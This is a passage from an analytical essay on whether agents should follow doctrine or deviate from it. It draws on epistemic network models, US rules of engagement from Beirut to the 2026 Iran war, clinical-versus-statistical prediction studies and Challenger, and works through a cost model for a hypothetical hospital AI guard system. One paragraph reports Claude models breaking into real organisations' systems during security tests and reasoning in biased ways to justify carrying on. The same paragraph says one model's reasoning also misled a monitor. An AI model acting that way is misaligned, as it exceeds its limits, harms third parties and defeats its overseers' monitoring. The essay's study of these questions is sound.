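Groups can also settle on an error even when no authority enforces it. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied a model in which scientists choose between two methods. They know the old method succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the figure is 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every scientist runs 1,000 trials of the method that seems better, then updates on those results and the results of neighbours in the network.

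Scientists who use the old method learn nothing about the new one, so if an unlucky run of results turns everyone against the new method, the group never discovers its mistake. This happened more often when every scientist saw all the results than when each saw only those of two neighbours, because a misleading result reached everyone at once when all results were shared. Groups that shared all their results also agreed sooner.

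Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) tested the model under a wider range of conditions and found that the harm from sharing usually disappears. With ten scientists, the harm was below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. The harm was also smaller in larger groups. Among 100 scientists, with the new method succeeding at Zollman's original rate of 50.1%, those who shared everything reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs, in an average of 20 rounds. Those who shared with only two neighbours always reached it, but took 1,977 rounds.

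So the effect occurs only with few scientists, small samples and nearly equal methods. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore worry less about it in real science, where they think many communities don't meet those conditions, but rare protective actions often do. The two procedures in the hospital network differ by two percentage points, but a hospital has a dozen incidents a year to learn from, while each of Zollman's scientists had 1,000 trials a round. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) reached a similar conclusion with another kind of model, in which variety among scientists helped only when the problem was hard enough.

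Rosenstock and colleagues don't recommend hiding results, even in hard cases. They prefer having some stubborn or exploratory researchers who keep working on the less promising theory, or requiring a certain amount of data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. They also examined a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which every scientist tries the apparently worse option at a fixed rate. Groups that shared less did better when that rate was low, but full sharing was best when it was high enough. A fixed rate gives a group the benefit of deviations without anyone having to disobey.

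Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that variety can also delay agreement on a theory that works. This drawback may be small if people differ only in which improvement they adopt. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members each adopted a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one available.

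### What happened in practice

On August 5, 1949, a wildfire at Mann Gulch in Montana blocked the route of a crew of firefighters who had parachuted in. With the fire closing on them, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit the grass ahead so he could shelter in the burnt patch. He tried to get the others to join him, but they kept running. The fire overran 16 men, and only Dodge and two who found another way out survived, according to Rothermel's *Mann Gulch Fire* (1993). In a statement quoted by Wildfire Today, Dodge said that his clothes were not even scorched. *Mann Gulch Fire* reports that he told the review board he had never heard of anyone setting such a fire and that it had just seemed logical.

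Firefighters later learned to use escape fires from a single case, at Mann Gulch. They didn't need a survival rate from many cases because the reason the escape fire worked was obvious: grass that has already burned can't burn again. This is the best kind of evidence a deviation can provide, but it requires people to see why the deviation worked. Even so, Rothermel mentions considerable controversy over the actions of the foreman and the crew. Mann Gulch is also weak evidence about grading, since someone trying to escape a fire is unlikely to be thinking about how his actions will be graded.

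In 2001, American airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers, on the assumption that hijackers wanted to bargain and would eventually let the aircraft land. That assumption no longer held on September 11, when hijackers flew aircraft into the World Trade Center. Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 learned of this by telephone and fought back. Their aircraft crashed in a field in Pennsylvania, killing everyone on board, but did not reach its target in Washington.

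Airlines and regulators soon abandoned the policy of cooperation. The main evidence against it came from the three other hijacked flights, which hit their targets. The policy would almost certainly have changed even if the passengers on Flight 93 had not revolted. Their revolt showed that resistance could stop such an attack, but it wasn't needed to show that the old assumption was wrong. As with a sudden rise in the hospital's failure rate, the error became clear from the results of following doctrine, in this case after many people had died.

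Sometimes a deviation is right and nobody learns from it. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, when the main cause is a bacterium. The usual explanation is that researchers stopped looking for bacteria in the stomach because a large study in 1954 found none, though *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines how much that study mattered. From 1958 a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, by all reports very successfully, but he could not get his results published and was eventually fined. The fine fits the argument for entrenchment well, but one doctor's account of his own patients would have been weak evidence even if he had not been fined. Medical opinion changed only after Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium in stomach samples and other researchers repeated their work.

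In medicine, most of the known corrections came from planned trials. The counts of reversals can't prove this, because the largest count includes only randomized trials. But for the five hospital practices whose scores or guidelines were challenged by contrary evidence, that evidence came from a trial in four cases and a review of charts in the fifth. In the trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack, doctors departed from common practice with permission, so researchers did not have to wait for individual doctors to do so on their own.

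Disagreement between authorities also creates variation. English and Brazilian doctors can each follow their own guideline on chest pain exactly and still produce records of two different procedures. Comparing those records is less reliable than running a trial because the patients and hospitals also differ, but it doesn't require any doctor to break a rule.

Unauthorised deviations are harder to replace as a source of ideas, because a trial can only compare procedures that somebody has thought of. Before Mann Gulch, the Forest Service would hardly have thought of testing an escape fire. But an agent with a better idea can often propose it without acting on it. A guard system that always isolates at once could still report that one more signal looked worth checking, and the hospital could then arrange a test. Dodge had no time to propose anything, and the premise is strongest for emergencies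 like his, in which the agent sees something that nobody considered when writing the doctrine and has to act before anyone can approve it.

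## Standing military rules and how they were revised

Rules on when soldiers and sailors may shoot are among the hardest doctrines to correct. Nobody can call back a missile, comparable incidents happen years apart, and no navy could run a randomized trial in which half its captains had to let the other side fire first. Armed forces still revise these rules, usually after a disaster, and enough of the American record since 1983 is public to trace how the rules were changed.

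### What the American rules require

Rules of engagement set out when, where and against whom forces may use force. The United States has a standing set that applies by default to operations abroad, and commanders adapt it to each mission. Much of it is secret, but *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of a handbook for American military lawyers, reprints unclassified parts of the edition issued on 13 June 2005. That edition still seems to be in force. Just Security, a website on law and security, calls it the most recent, and *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) treated it as the main reference for American practice in March 2026.

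Under these rules, a unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces or against people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. A ship's captain may therefore fire first after judging that an attack is imminent, but should give a warning if there is time. The response can be more violent than the threat, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is needed to respond decisively.

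Once a senior authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight because they belong to it, rather than because of anything they are doing. Troops may not attack members who are surrendering or are too sick or badly wounded to fight.

The defence secretary approves the standing rules, and commanders adapt them through supplemental measures. Only the president, the secretary or a regional commander can permit an otherwise restricted weapon or tactic. Lower commanders can add restrictions, such as a ban on shelling targets that nobody can see, but they cannot take away a unit's right to defend itself. If they tighten rules that the secretary has approved, they must report it. They can also request wider authority and explain why the existing rules don't suit the mission. These reports and requests let officials in Washington learn where commanders find the rules too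 loose or too tight without anyone having to break them.

The text also states that the rules can never replace a commander's judgement. An officer who uses that judgement is hardly deviating from doctrine, even if the decision turns out badly. Much then depends on how superiors grade the judgement afterwards.

### Beirut, the Stark and the Vincennes

On 23 October 1983, a suicide bomber drove a truck into the headquarters of American peacekeepers at Beirut airport and killed 241 Marines and sailors. Two sentries saw the truck, but neither had a magazine in his rifle. One managed to load but didn't fire. Lorenz's encyclopedia entry *Rules of Engagement* cites a rule against loading without instructions from a commissioned officer. But *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins, 1994), a study by a US Army lawyer, reports that the card in the sentries' pockets required them to have a magazine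 loaded, and that they had received contradictory rules. If both accounts are right, local orders had overridden the card.

An official commission found that the rules, which stressed firing only if fired upon and avoiding harm to civilians, had contributed to a mindset that left the Marines less ready for such an attack. The commission also criticised the lack of guidance on vehicle bombs and the inadequate training. President Reagan accepted responsibility and opposed punishing the local commanders. According to Martins, the only institutional change to the rules for ground troops was a reminder at the top, in capital letters, that troops have a right to defend themselves.

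The navy had already considered whether a ship must be hit before it can fire. Parks (1989), writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, recalls that American rules were close to anarchy in 1979, when the head of the navy ordered a study to standardise them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the resulting peacetime rules for ships in 1981 and replaced them in June 1986 with a version for all the services. Both versions allowed commanders to fire first in response to hostile intent.

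On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The rules of engagement allowed the ship's captain to fire if he judged that the jet showed hostile intent. He did not fire, and two missiles from the jet killed 37 of his sailors. The navy blamed failures in the ship's warning and weapons systems and poor decisions by its officers, including the captain, but not the rules. Martins notes, however, that the rules also required a graduated series of steps before shooting, which may have encouraged caution.

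The authorities soon shortened that series and added specific signs of hostile intent, which Martins takes as an implicit admission that captains could have read the old rules too restrictively. Parks describes an emphatic message to commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to be shot at before acting in self-defence and had a clear duty to protect their units. In September 1987, the United States also reissued its warnings to ships and aircraft in the area.

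On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from a nearby airport. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had picked up a signal from an Iranian military aircraft on the runway and attributed it to the airliner. They then disregarded accurate readings, including the airliner's altitude, because they believed an F-14 fighter was attacking them. The official investigation concluded that the captain, given the information he used and the little time he had, "acted in a prudent manner".

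Parks defends the standard behind this verdict by citing the trial of a German general after the Second World War. The court thought the general's decisions were wrong in hindsight but judged him only on what he could reasonably have known. This standard protects officers from outcome bias. The verdicts still gave other captains a reason to shoot early, because the navy blamed an officer who held his fire and lost 37 of his crew, and cleared one who fired and killed 290 civilians. The cases differed in other ways, since the Stark's officers had also failed to get their defences ready, but a captain thinking about his career might give those differences little weight.

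### Whether one correction caused the next error

These events seem to show a shift from too much restraint to too little. Marines in Beirut and the USS Stark in the Gulf were too slow to shoot, which led to looser rules, and then the USS Vincennes shot too soon. *Rules of Engagement* (Phillips, 1993), a study by a Canadian officer, treats finding a middle ground between the Stark and the Vincennes as an obvious concern for every commander.

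The Vincennes investigators listed the thought of the Stark among the human factors that affected the decision to fire. Martins finds it plausible that the captain would not have fired if the revised rules had not let him treat the airliner's failure to answer warnings as hostile intent. The Beirut bombing had a similar influence on ground troops. Marines in Panama a few years later cited it as their reason for objecting to a rule that required them to shout a warning before shooting.

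But the revised rules probably explain only a small part of what happened on the Vincennes. The right to fire first was years older than the attack on the Stark, so a captain who believed that a fighter was attacking him during a battle could have fired under the old rules too. The decisive mistake was misidentifying the aircraft, and people have made that kind of mistake without any change in their rules. Parks compares it to a 1939 incident in which British Spitfire pilots shot down British Hurricanes, mistaking them for the German fighters they expected to see.

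Other crews also showed restraint. The day before the airliner was shot down, the cruiser USS Halsey met a real Iranian F-14 and warned it away. In January 1989, two American pilots near Libya turned away from approaching MiG fighters five times before shooting them down, which Parks considers more cautious than their rules required. The pilots' caution might have been a reaction to the Vincennes, but the next edition of the written rules, issued less than four months after the airliner was shot down, made only minor refinements.

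| Edition | Background | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 (ships only) | A study of disorganised rules | Standardised peacetime rules, including the right to fire first |
| June 1986 | The 1981 rules | Covered all the services |
| October 1988 | The Stark and the Vincennes | Made minor refinements |
| 1994 | An extensive review after the incidents of the 1980s | Replaced "peacetime" rules with "standing" rules |
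| January 2000 | The 1994 rules | Listed individual self-defence as an inherent right |
| June 2005 | New commands and homeland defence | Let unit commanders limit individual self-defence, and added rules for operations inside the United States |

Two incidents aren't enough to show how much the change in the rules contributed. The deaths of 37 sailors probably affected the Vincennes crew more than the new wording did. A rule to shoot sooner will always reduce the risk of failing to stop an attack but increase the risk of firing on a harmless aircraft, whereas better identification of aircraft reduces both. Much of the trouble on both ships was bad information, which no revision of the rules would have corrected.

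A reader can also find errors in rules by testing them against a hypothetical case, without anyone disobeying an order. After Beirut, written rules commonly included a statement that nothing limited a soldier's right to defend himself. Martins pointed out in 1994 that this gave a soldier no guidance if his commander ordered him to hold his fire so that the rest of the squad could surprise the enemy. The 2005 edition allowed unit commanders to limit individual self-defence, though there is no evidence that his article caused the change.

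### When the grade is a court martial

American troops who served in Somalia from 1992 to 1994 could be convicted of a crime for a shooting. *Rules—in a Knife Fight?* (Fimple, 2003), a naval officer's study, reports that commanders reviewed every shooting incident. One soldier was investigated for firing into the air to raise the alarm about an intruder. A Marine sergeant was convicted of aggravated assault because he shot at a man who was grabbing his sunglasses. The sergeant had thought the man was attacking him. Another Marine killed a youth who was carrying what looked like a bomb, and a review found that the Marine had acted in self-defence.

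In the best-known case, a court martial convicted James Mowris, an army specialist, of negligent homicide in 1993 after a fleeing, unarmed Somali died from what Mowris said was a warning shot. The responsible commander later set the conviction aside, but Martins quotes a colonel who served in Somalia as saying some soldiers had become "reluctant to fire even when fired upon". The effect took weeks to undo. Fimple describes Marines who used pepper spray on a man attacking a comrade with a knife, although the rules allowed them to shoot.

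This is good evidence that grading changes behaviour, though it comes from officers who thought the rules or the prosecutions had gone too far. The soldiers had also become more cautious than the doctrine required. It plainly allowed them to return fire, but they acted on their guess about what a prosecutor would accept. If reasonable doctrine is enforced erratically, people may follow a worse, unwritten rule instead.

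The classic story of courts martial preserving bad doctrine comes from the Royal Navy. Eighteenth-century British fleets usually fought in a single line, which kept ships from getting in each other's way but made decisive victories rare. Off Toulon in 1744, Admiral Thomas Mathews left the line to attack. His second-in-command, Richard Lestock, hung back with his ships and later argued that Mathews's signal to keep the line was still flying. The courts dismissed Mathews from the navy and acquitted Lestock.

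In 1756, off Minorca, Admiral John Byng took care to keep his ships in order and told his captain that he wanted to avoid Mathews's mistake. The French fleet got away and Minorca fell. A court martial convicted Byng of failing to do his utmost, and a firing squad shot him in March 1757. British admirals later won victories by breaking through the enemy's line, most famously at the Saintes in 1782 and at Trafalgar in 1805.

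In 1972 John Creswell, a naval officer turned historian, disputed historians' long-held view that fear had kept tactics from changing. Edward Hawke won a major battle in October 1747, months after Mathews's dismissal, by letting his ships chase the enemy without keeping a line. He did so again at Quiberon Bay in 1759, two years after Byng's execution. These battles don't settle the matter, because British doctrine allowed a chase when the enemy was running away, and the harder question was what to do against a fleet that stood and fought.

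Other causes help explain the delay. Admirals needed better flag signals before they could direct complicated attacks, and at the Saintes a change of wind opened the gaps in the French line. Byng's remark shows that the verdict on Mathews influenced at least one admiral at a critical moment, but it doesn't establish that the verdict held back a whole navy for decades, especially since the court that tried Byng punished him for too little aggression.

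### Martins's case for training over legislation

Martins concluded that the army was treating rules of engagement too much like laws. Under what he called the legislative model, authorities write rules, soldiers consult and interpret them, and lawyers prosecute violations. This works for a business executive filing a tax return, who has time to read the rules and an adviser to explain them, but a private on guard duty has neither. Guidance reaches the private through as many as nine levels of command, each of which can add to it, and commanders below brigade level have no lawyer readily available.

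The wording also varied between units. Martins found four versions of the basic right to self-defence in the standing rules of four large infantry units. One mentioned only returning fire and left out hostile intent, so a soldier who took it literally would have had to wait to be fired on.

His most important objection comes from psychology. People can hold only about five to nine pieces of information in working memory, and under stress they fall back on familiar patterns. A soldier who has a few seconds to decide will therefore do what he has practised, whatever the card in his pocket tells him. Martins proposed to train every soldier in four principles, with the initials RAMP:

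- **Return** fire with aimed fire.
- **Anticipate** attack, but use force first only if there are clear signs of hostile intent.
- **Measure** the amount of force, if there is time.
- **Protect** only human life, and property that the commander has designated, with deadly force.

Soldiers would practise the four principles in scenarios based on real incidents, much as they practise clearing a jammed rifle. For a particular mission, commanders would add to them rather than write a new set of rules. Mistakes made in good faith would mostly become training material, leaving courts martial for real crimes.

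Martins had no comparison of units trained in the two ways, so his case rests on general psychology and on incidents like those in Beirut and Somalia. The military lawyers' handbook has still adopted much of his reasoning. It warns that nobody can consult a card in a crisis, so troops must depend on principles absorbed in training, and it recommends realistic exercises over classroom teaching.

His proposal would probably make errors in doctrine easier to find, because soldiers who don't expect prosecution for an honest mistake have less reason to hide what happened. It would probably also make those errors harder to remove, because a principle that has become second nature is harder to withdraw than a line on a card. March's simulated organisation learned less when its members absorbed the official view quickly. The four principles are broad enough that they may seldom need to change, but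 the signs of hostile intent that soldiers learn from the scenarios will go out of date much sooner, because enemies change their methods. For example, a sentry trained to watch for snipers could apply all four principles and still not recognise a truck bomb.

### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary since January 2025, believes American rules of engagement have been too restrictive. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) quotes his 2024 book, complaining that "academic rules of engagement" constrained American troops. In September 2025 he told hundreds of generals and admirals there would be no more "politically correct" rules. On 2 March 2026 he promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war against Iran and said America fights to win and does not "waste time, or lives", according to The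 New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*.

He argues that restrictions that don't help win a war prolong it and cause American deaths. Some history supports him. Martins reports that during the Vietnam War, American aircraft waited an average of fifteen and a half days for permission to strike targets along the enemy's supply line in southern Laos, and by then the intelligence was often out of date. The hesitant soldiers in Somalia also fit his argument, although fear of prosecution seems to have affected them more than the rules did.

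The Trump administration has made its public changes without issuing a new edition of the standing rules. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that President Trump widened the range of people American forces could target. The administration also dismissed the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, which Hegseth defended as a way to prevent "roadblocks" to the president's orders.

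Hegseth also cut a programme that helped commanders avoid harming civilians. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) describes a poll of senior commanders in early 2025. Their options were to cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, the smallest on offer, and two rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that losing the programme would make American attacks less efficient because they would be more likely to hit the wrong targets. Hegseth kept only a handful of its staff, though the programme may now be partly revived.

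In *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses the Defense Department of deliberately weakening the safeguards that keep its forces within the laws of war. Critics can also point to civilian deaths. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, all in three airstrikes in Yemen, compared with two in 2024 and one in 2023, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars put the toll in Yemen at 258 or more. The Pentagon's figure also excludes about 120 people killed in strikes on boats that the administration says were smuggling drugs.

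These figures don't show that looser rules caused the deaths. The United States fought a major air campaign in 2025 and nothing comparable in the two years before. Its operations also killed nearly 500 civilians in 2017, long before Hegseth took office. A fair comparison would need the number of strikes, the kinds of targets and the rules for each mission, most of which are secret.

Even complete figures might not settle the dispute, because the two sides may weigh the same deaths differently. Suppose a captain faces an unidentified aircraft. If it is hostile and he holds his fire, 37 of his crew will die, as on the Stark. If it is an airliner and he fires, 290 people on board will die, as on the Iranian flight. To minimise expected deaths, he should fire only if he is at least 89% sure that the aircraft is hostile. If he values each of his sailors' lives as much as the lives of ten strangers,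 the threshold falls to 44%. Two people who agreed on every fact could therefore disagree about whether a rule requiring captains to fire at 60% certainty was wrong.

Governments also have political aims. According to Phillips, Britain wanted the world to see it as the victim in the Falklands War of 1982, and the admiral in command feared he would be ordered to let the enemy shoot first. A government that had knowingly accepted the risk of such an order would not have taken the loss of a ship as proof that the rule was wrong. In medicine, by contrast, nearly everyone agrees that a treatment has failed if it kills more patients than it saves.

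Hegseth and his critics would still both recognise some errors, such as a missile hitting the wrong building. In the first days of the war with Iran, an attack on a girls' school in Minab killed at least 175 people. The New Republic reported that satellite images showed the school as part of a naval base in 2013 but walled off from it in 2016, which raised the question of whether the attackers had used outdated information. Finding and correcting errors like that requires strike investigators, and records that others can check. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

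## The case for holding agents to doctrine

The last premise of the argument for entrenchment is that losing corrections to conformity does more harm than conformity prevents. Psychologists have studied the harm it prevents since the 1950s by comparing people who are free to override a rule with the rule itself, and have found that the people usually do worse.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist predicting whether a professor will go to the cinema that night. An equation based on the professor's age, academic field and personality gives a probability of 90%. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the equation, which could not have included every accident of this kind.

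Meehl accepted that people should override a rule when they know a decisive fact it leaves out, but they also override rules when they know no such fact. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 studies that compared experts with statistical rules. In almost all of them, the rule did at least as well as the experts. In one study, psychologists used a personality test to tell neurotic patients from psychotic ones. A formula that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others was right about 70% of the time, and the best psychologist 67%. Some of the psychologists later saw the formula's answer and could use it or ignore it. They improved, but they would have done better still by always following it.

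Dawes and colleagues concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions to statistical rules. They thought clinicians might beat the rules by overriding them more sparingly, though nobody had properly tested this. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's later summary of 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician, though in nearly half clinical and statistical prediction were about equally accurate.

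A good rule is hard to beat. Suppose a rule gives a drug to everyone in a group, and the drug helps 95% of them and harms the other 5% by the same amount. A doctor who withholds it from patients who seem to belong to the 5% does better than the rule only if she classifies more than 95% of patients correctly. If the drug harms 30% of the group, the threshold falls to 70%. An exception as obvious as a broken leg would meet either threshold, but a hunch about a patient would probably miss the higher one.

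Statisticians usually fit such rules to recorded outcomes, whereas much doctrine rests only on expert opinion. The finding that people seldom beat a tested rule is therefore a weaker argument for enforcing an untested one. Part of the advantage may still carry over to doctrine, because any clear rule, unlike a person, gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

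*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Its makers had picked the questions that best predicted how workers later performed. Managers saw the ratings but could hire any applicant.

Half the workers left these jobs within 99 days, and the firms paid to train every replacement, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%, but the gain was smaller at locations where managers overruled the test more often.

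The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. But across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time. That figure comes from comparing managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

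Some rejected applicants got jobs at the same firms in a later month, so they could be compared more directly with the people hired ahead of them. Greens stayed 14% longer and yellows 12% longer than the reds a manager had first chosen over them. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too uncertain to mean much. The managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for faster work either, because making more exceptions wasn't associated with higher output per hour among the quarter of workers for whom the firms had figures.

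The study was observational. The researchers could see who was hired but not who turned down an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all went elsewhere would seem to have made exceptions. The result held when they looked only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, where this should have happened less often. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs.

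The exceptions gave the test's makers new evidence about how yellow and red applicants perform, a benefit the study didn't count.

### Doctors who departed from a stroke guideline

A team of economists and physicians reached a similar conclusion about doctors and then largely reversed it. It studied atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. The blood thinner warfarin prevents about two-thirds of these strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. From 2006, American guidelines based the decision to prescribe it on a score called CHADS2. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke.

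*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) followed nearly 5,800 doctors and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US veterans' health system from 2002 to 2013, and identified when each doctor's notes first mentioned the score. Before that date, doctors gave warfarin to about half of their patients, almost regardless of the score. Afterwards they followed the guideline a little more closely but still departed from it in over 40% of cases.

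To see whether the departures were justified, the team used machine learning on data from eight randomized trials to estimate how much warfarin would reduce each patient's risk of stroke. The doctors did about as well as random assignment would have, treating 49.8% of patients and preventing 49.8% of the preventable strokes. Giving the same number of prescriptions strictly to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 59%. That is 18% more than the doctors prevented, though a 2022 version of *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* lowered the gain to 14%.

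These estimates treated the extra bleeding as unrelated to the patient's score, because the trials had shown no clear differences between patients. In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (2025), Abaluck, Agha and colleagues questioned that assumption. The trials had enrolled people with an average bleeding risk of 2.7%, compared with 5.0% among the veterans. The veterans for whom warfarin would prevent the most strokes also tended to be the most likely to bleed, and CHADS2 includes no method for weighing the two risks.

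The team compared two possibilities. If the extra bleeding is unrelated to the benefit, none of the doctors did better than strictly following the score. If the extra bleeding is proportional to the risk a patient already has, more than 90% of them did better, and strictly following the score could be worse than choosing patients at random. The trials are too small to show which is true.

Two hypothetical patients show how an assumption about bleeding risk can reverse who should get warfarin. The drug would lower an elderly woman's yearly risk of stroke by six percentage points and a younger man's by three. Without it, her yearly risk of a major bleed is 8% and his is 1%. The example treats a stroke and a major bleed as equally bad. If warfarin adds 4.5 points of bleeding risk for everyone, she has a net benefit of 1.5 points and he has a net harm of 1.5, so the score correctly ranks her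 first. If it instead doubles each patient's existing bleeding risk, she ends up two points worse off and he ends up two points better off, so a doctor who treated only him would be right.

According to Chan's summary of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, ranking patients by how likely doctors as a group were to treat them worked better than strictly following the guidelines, when the team allowed for both possibilities. Pooling evens out the inconsistency of individual doctors, and consistency was one of the advantages Dawes and colleagues saw in rules. The doctors may therefore have known something useful as a group, even though each applied it inconsistently.

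### What the agent knows that the rule omits

*Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2017) raises the general version of this problem. A guideline sorts patients by a few characteristics, while a clinician sees many more. If clinicians knew the true probability of every outcome, the additional details could only help, because clinicians could always ignore them and follow the guideline. Real clinicians don't know those probabilities and can misuse the details, as Meehl's work suggests. So theory alone can't settle whether a guideline or a clinician will do better.

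In a column from the same year, *Improving Patient Care Using Clinical Guidelines and Judgement*, Manski writes that people assume adhering to guidelines is always preferable, although no analysis of patients' welfare supports this. He would treat clinical judgement as a problem of deciding under uncertainty, which has several reasonable solutions but no best one. He also favours deliberately varying treatment in order to learn.

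Manski's objection is persuasive, and the two versions of the stroke study illustrate it well. It also suggests a limit on what Meehl's evidence can prove. Most of those studies scored predictions, and a method that makes fewer errors overall can still lead to worse decisions if its errors are more harmful. In the hospital network, a guard system might detect a ventilator running on a suspect segment, an important fact that the rule "isolate at once" doesn't take into account. The system would be right to delay isolation, even if its general predictions about intruders were worse than a simple formula's.

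Extra knowledge helps only an agent that interprets it fairly, and some AI agents have not. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and showed bias in their reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real, and when Anthropic later showed the record to one of its monitors, the model's reasoning misled the monitor too. This favours grading such agents strictly on what they do, whatever reasons they give. But their fault was persisting with an assigned task, and one model behaved better by abandoning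 it when it realised that the target was real. The incidents therefore support strict limits more than strict procedures. Growing competence is a reason to give agents more latitude, because a better agent should find more real exceptions and fewer imaginary ones. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but 30% is still far too high to leave the limits to the agent's discretion.

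### How exceptions became routine before Challenger

Departures from doctrine that do no visible harm can still be dangerous, because people get used to them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

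NASA had known of problems with the shuttle's booster joint since the late 1970s. Engineers would find a fault, fix it, and later find another. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that because the shuttle kept returning, the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. At each review, NASA compared the latest damage with what it had accepted at the previous one, so the limit moved a little at a time without anyone deciding on the total change. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

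The shuttle's 24 earlier missions were weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. If the seals had carried a 4% risk of disaster on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 38%.

Unpunished departures from doctrine can add up to a worse doctrine that nobody chose, which is a good argument for conformity. In the hospital network, an operator who waits five minutes before isolating a machine, to avoid disrupting a ward, will usually get away with it. Waiting five minutes then becomes the custom, and another operator tries waiting ten.

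It is much less clear that grading people against procedure would have saved Challenger. Astronomy, drawing on Vaughan's work, reports that NASA's staff followed every prescribed procedure. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside an organisation. A grader who scored the launch decision against the practice of January 1986 would probably have passed it. To notice that the standard for the seals had slipped, the grader would have needed the original standard and a record of every decision to relax it.

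### When conformity pays

Conformity pays when the harm from the deviations it prevents exceeds the value of the corrections it delays:

*D* × *h* > *V* × *T*

*D* is the number of deviations that grading prevents in a year, and *h* is the average net harm each would have done. *V* is the harm that a corrected doctrine would prevent each year. *T* is how many years sooner, on average, the correction would come if one year's deviations were allowed. If a trial would have exposed the error just as soon, *T* is zero and conformity doesn't delay learning.

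Suppose a company's guard systems handle 10,000 incidents a year in 100 hospitals of equal size, and strict grading would prevent 500 deviations, one in 20 of which is an improvement. As in the earlier examples, improvements fail 2% of the time, isolating at once fails 4% of the time and the other deviations fail 8% of the time. The 475 harmful deviations cause 19 more failures than isolating at once would, and the 25 improvements prevent half a failure. Strict grading therefore prevents 18.5 failures a year, or 0.037 per deviation, even though training suppresses good and bad deviations alike.

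Correcting the doctrine everywhere would prevent 200 failures a year. Holding agents to doctrine is therefore better unless a year of deviations brings the correction forward by more than about 34 days (18.5/200 of a year).

The answer depends on what happens to the 25 improvements. Suppose the doctrine would otherwise last five more years, and each improvement has a 1% chance that somebody sees why it worked and gets the doctrine changed. The chance of at least one such change in a year is then 22%.

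| What happens to improvements | Failures that a year of deviations causes | Later failures it prevents, on average | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices them | 18.5 | 0 | Conformity |
| Somebody notices 1% of them, but only that hospital changes | 18.5 | 2.2 | Conformity |
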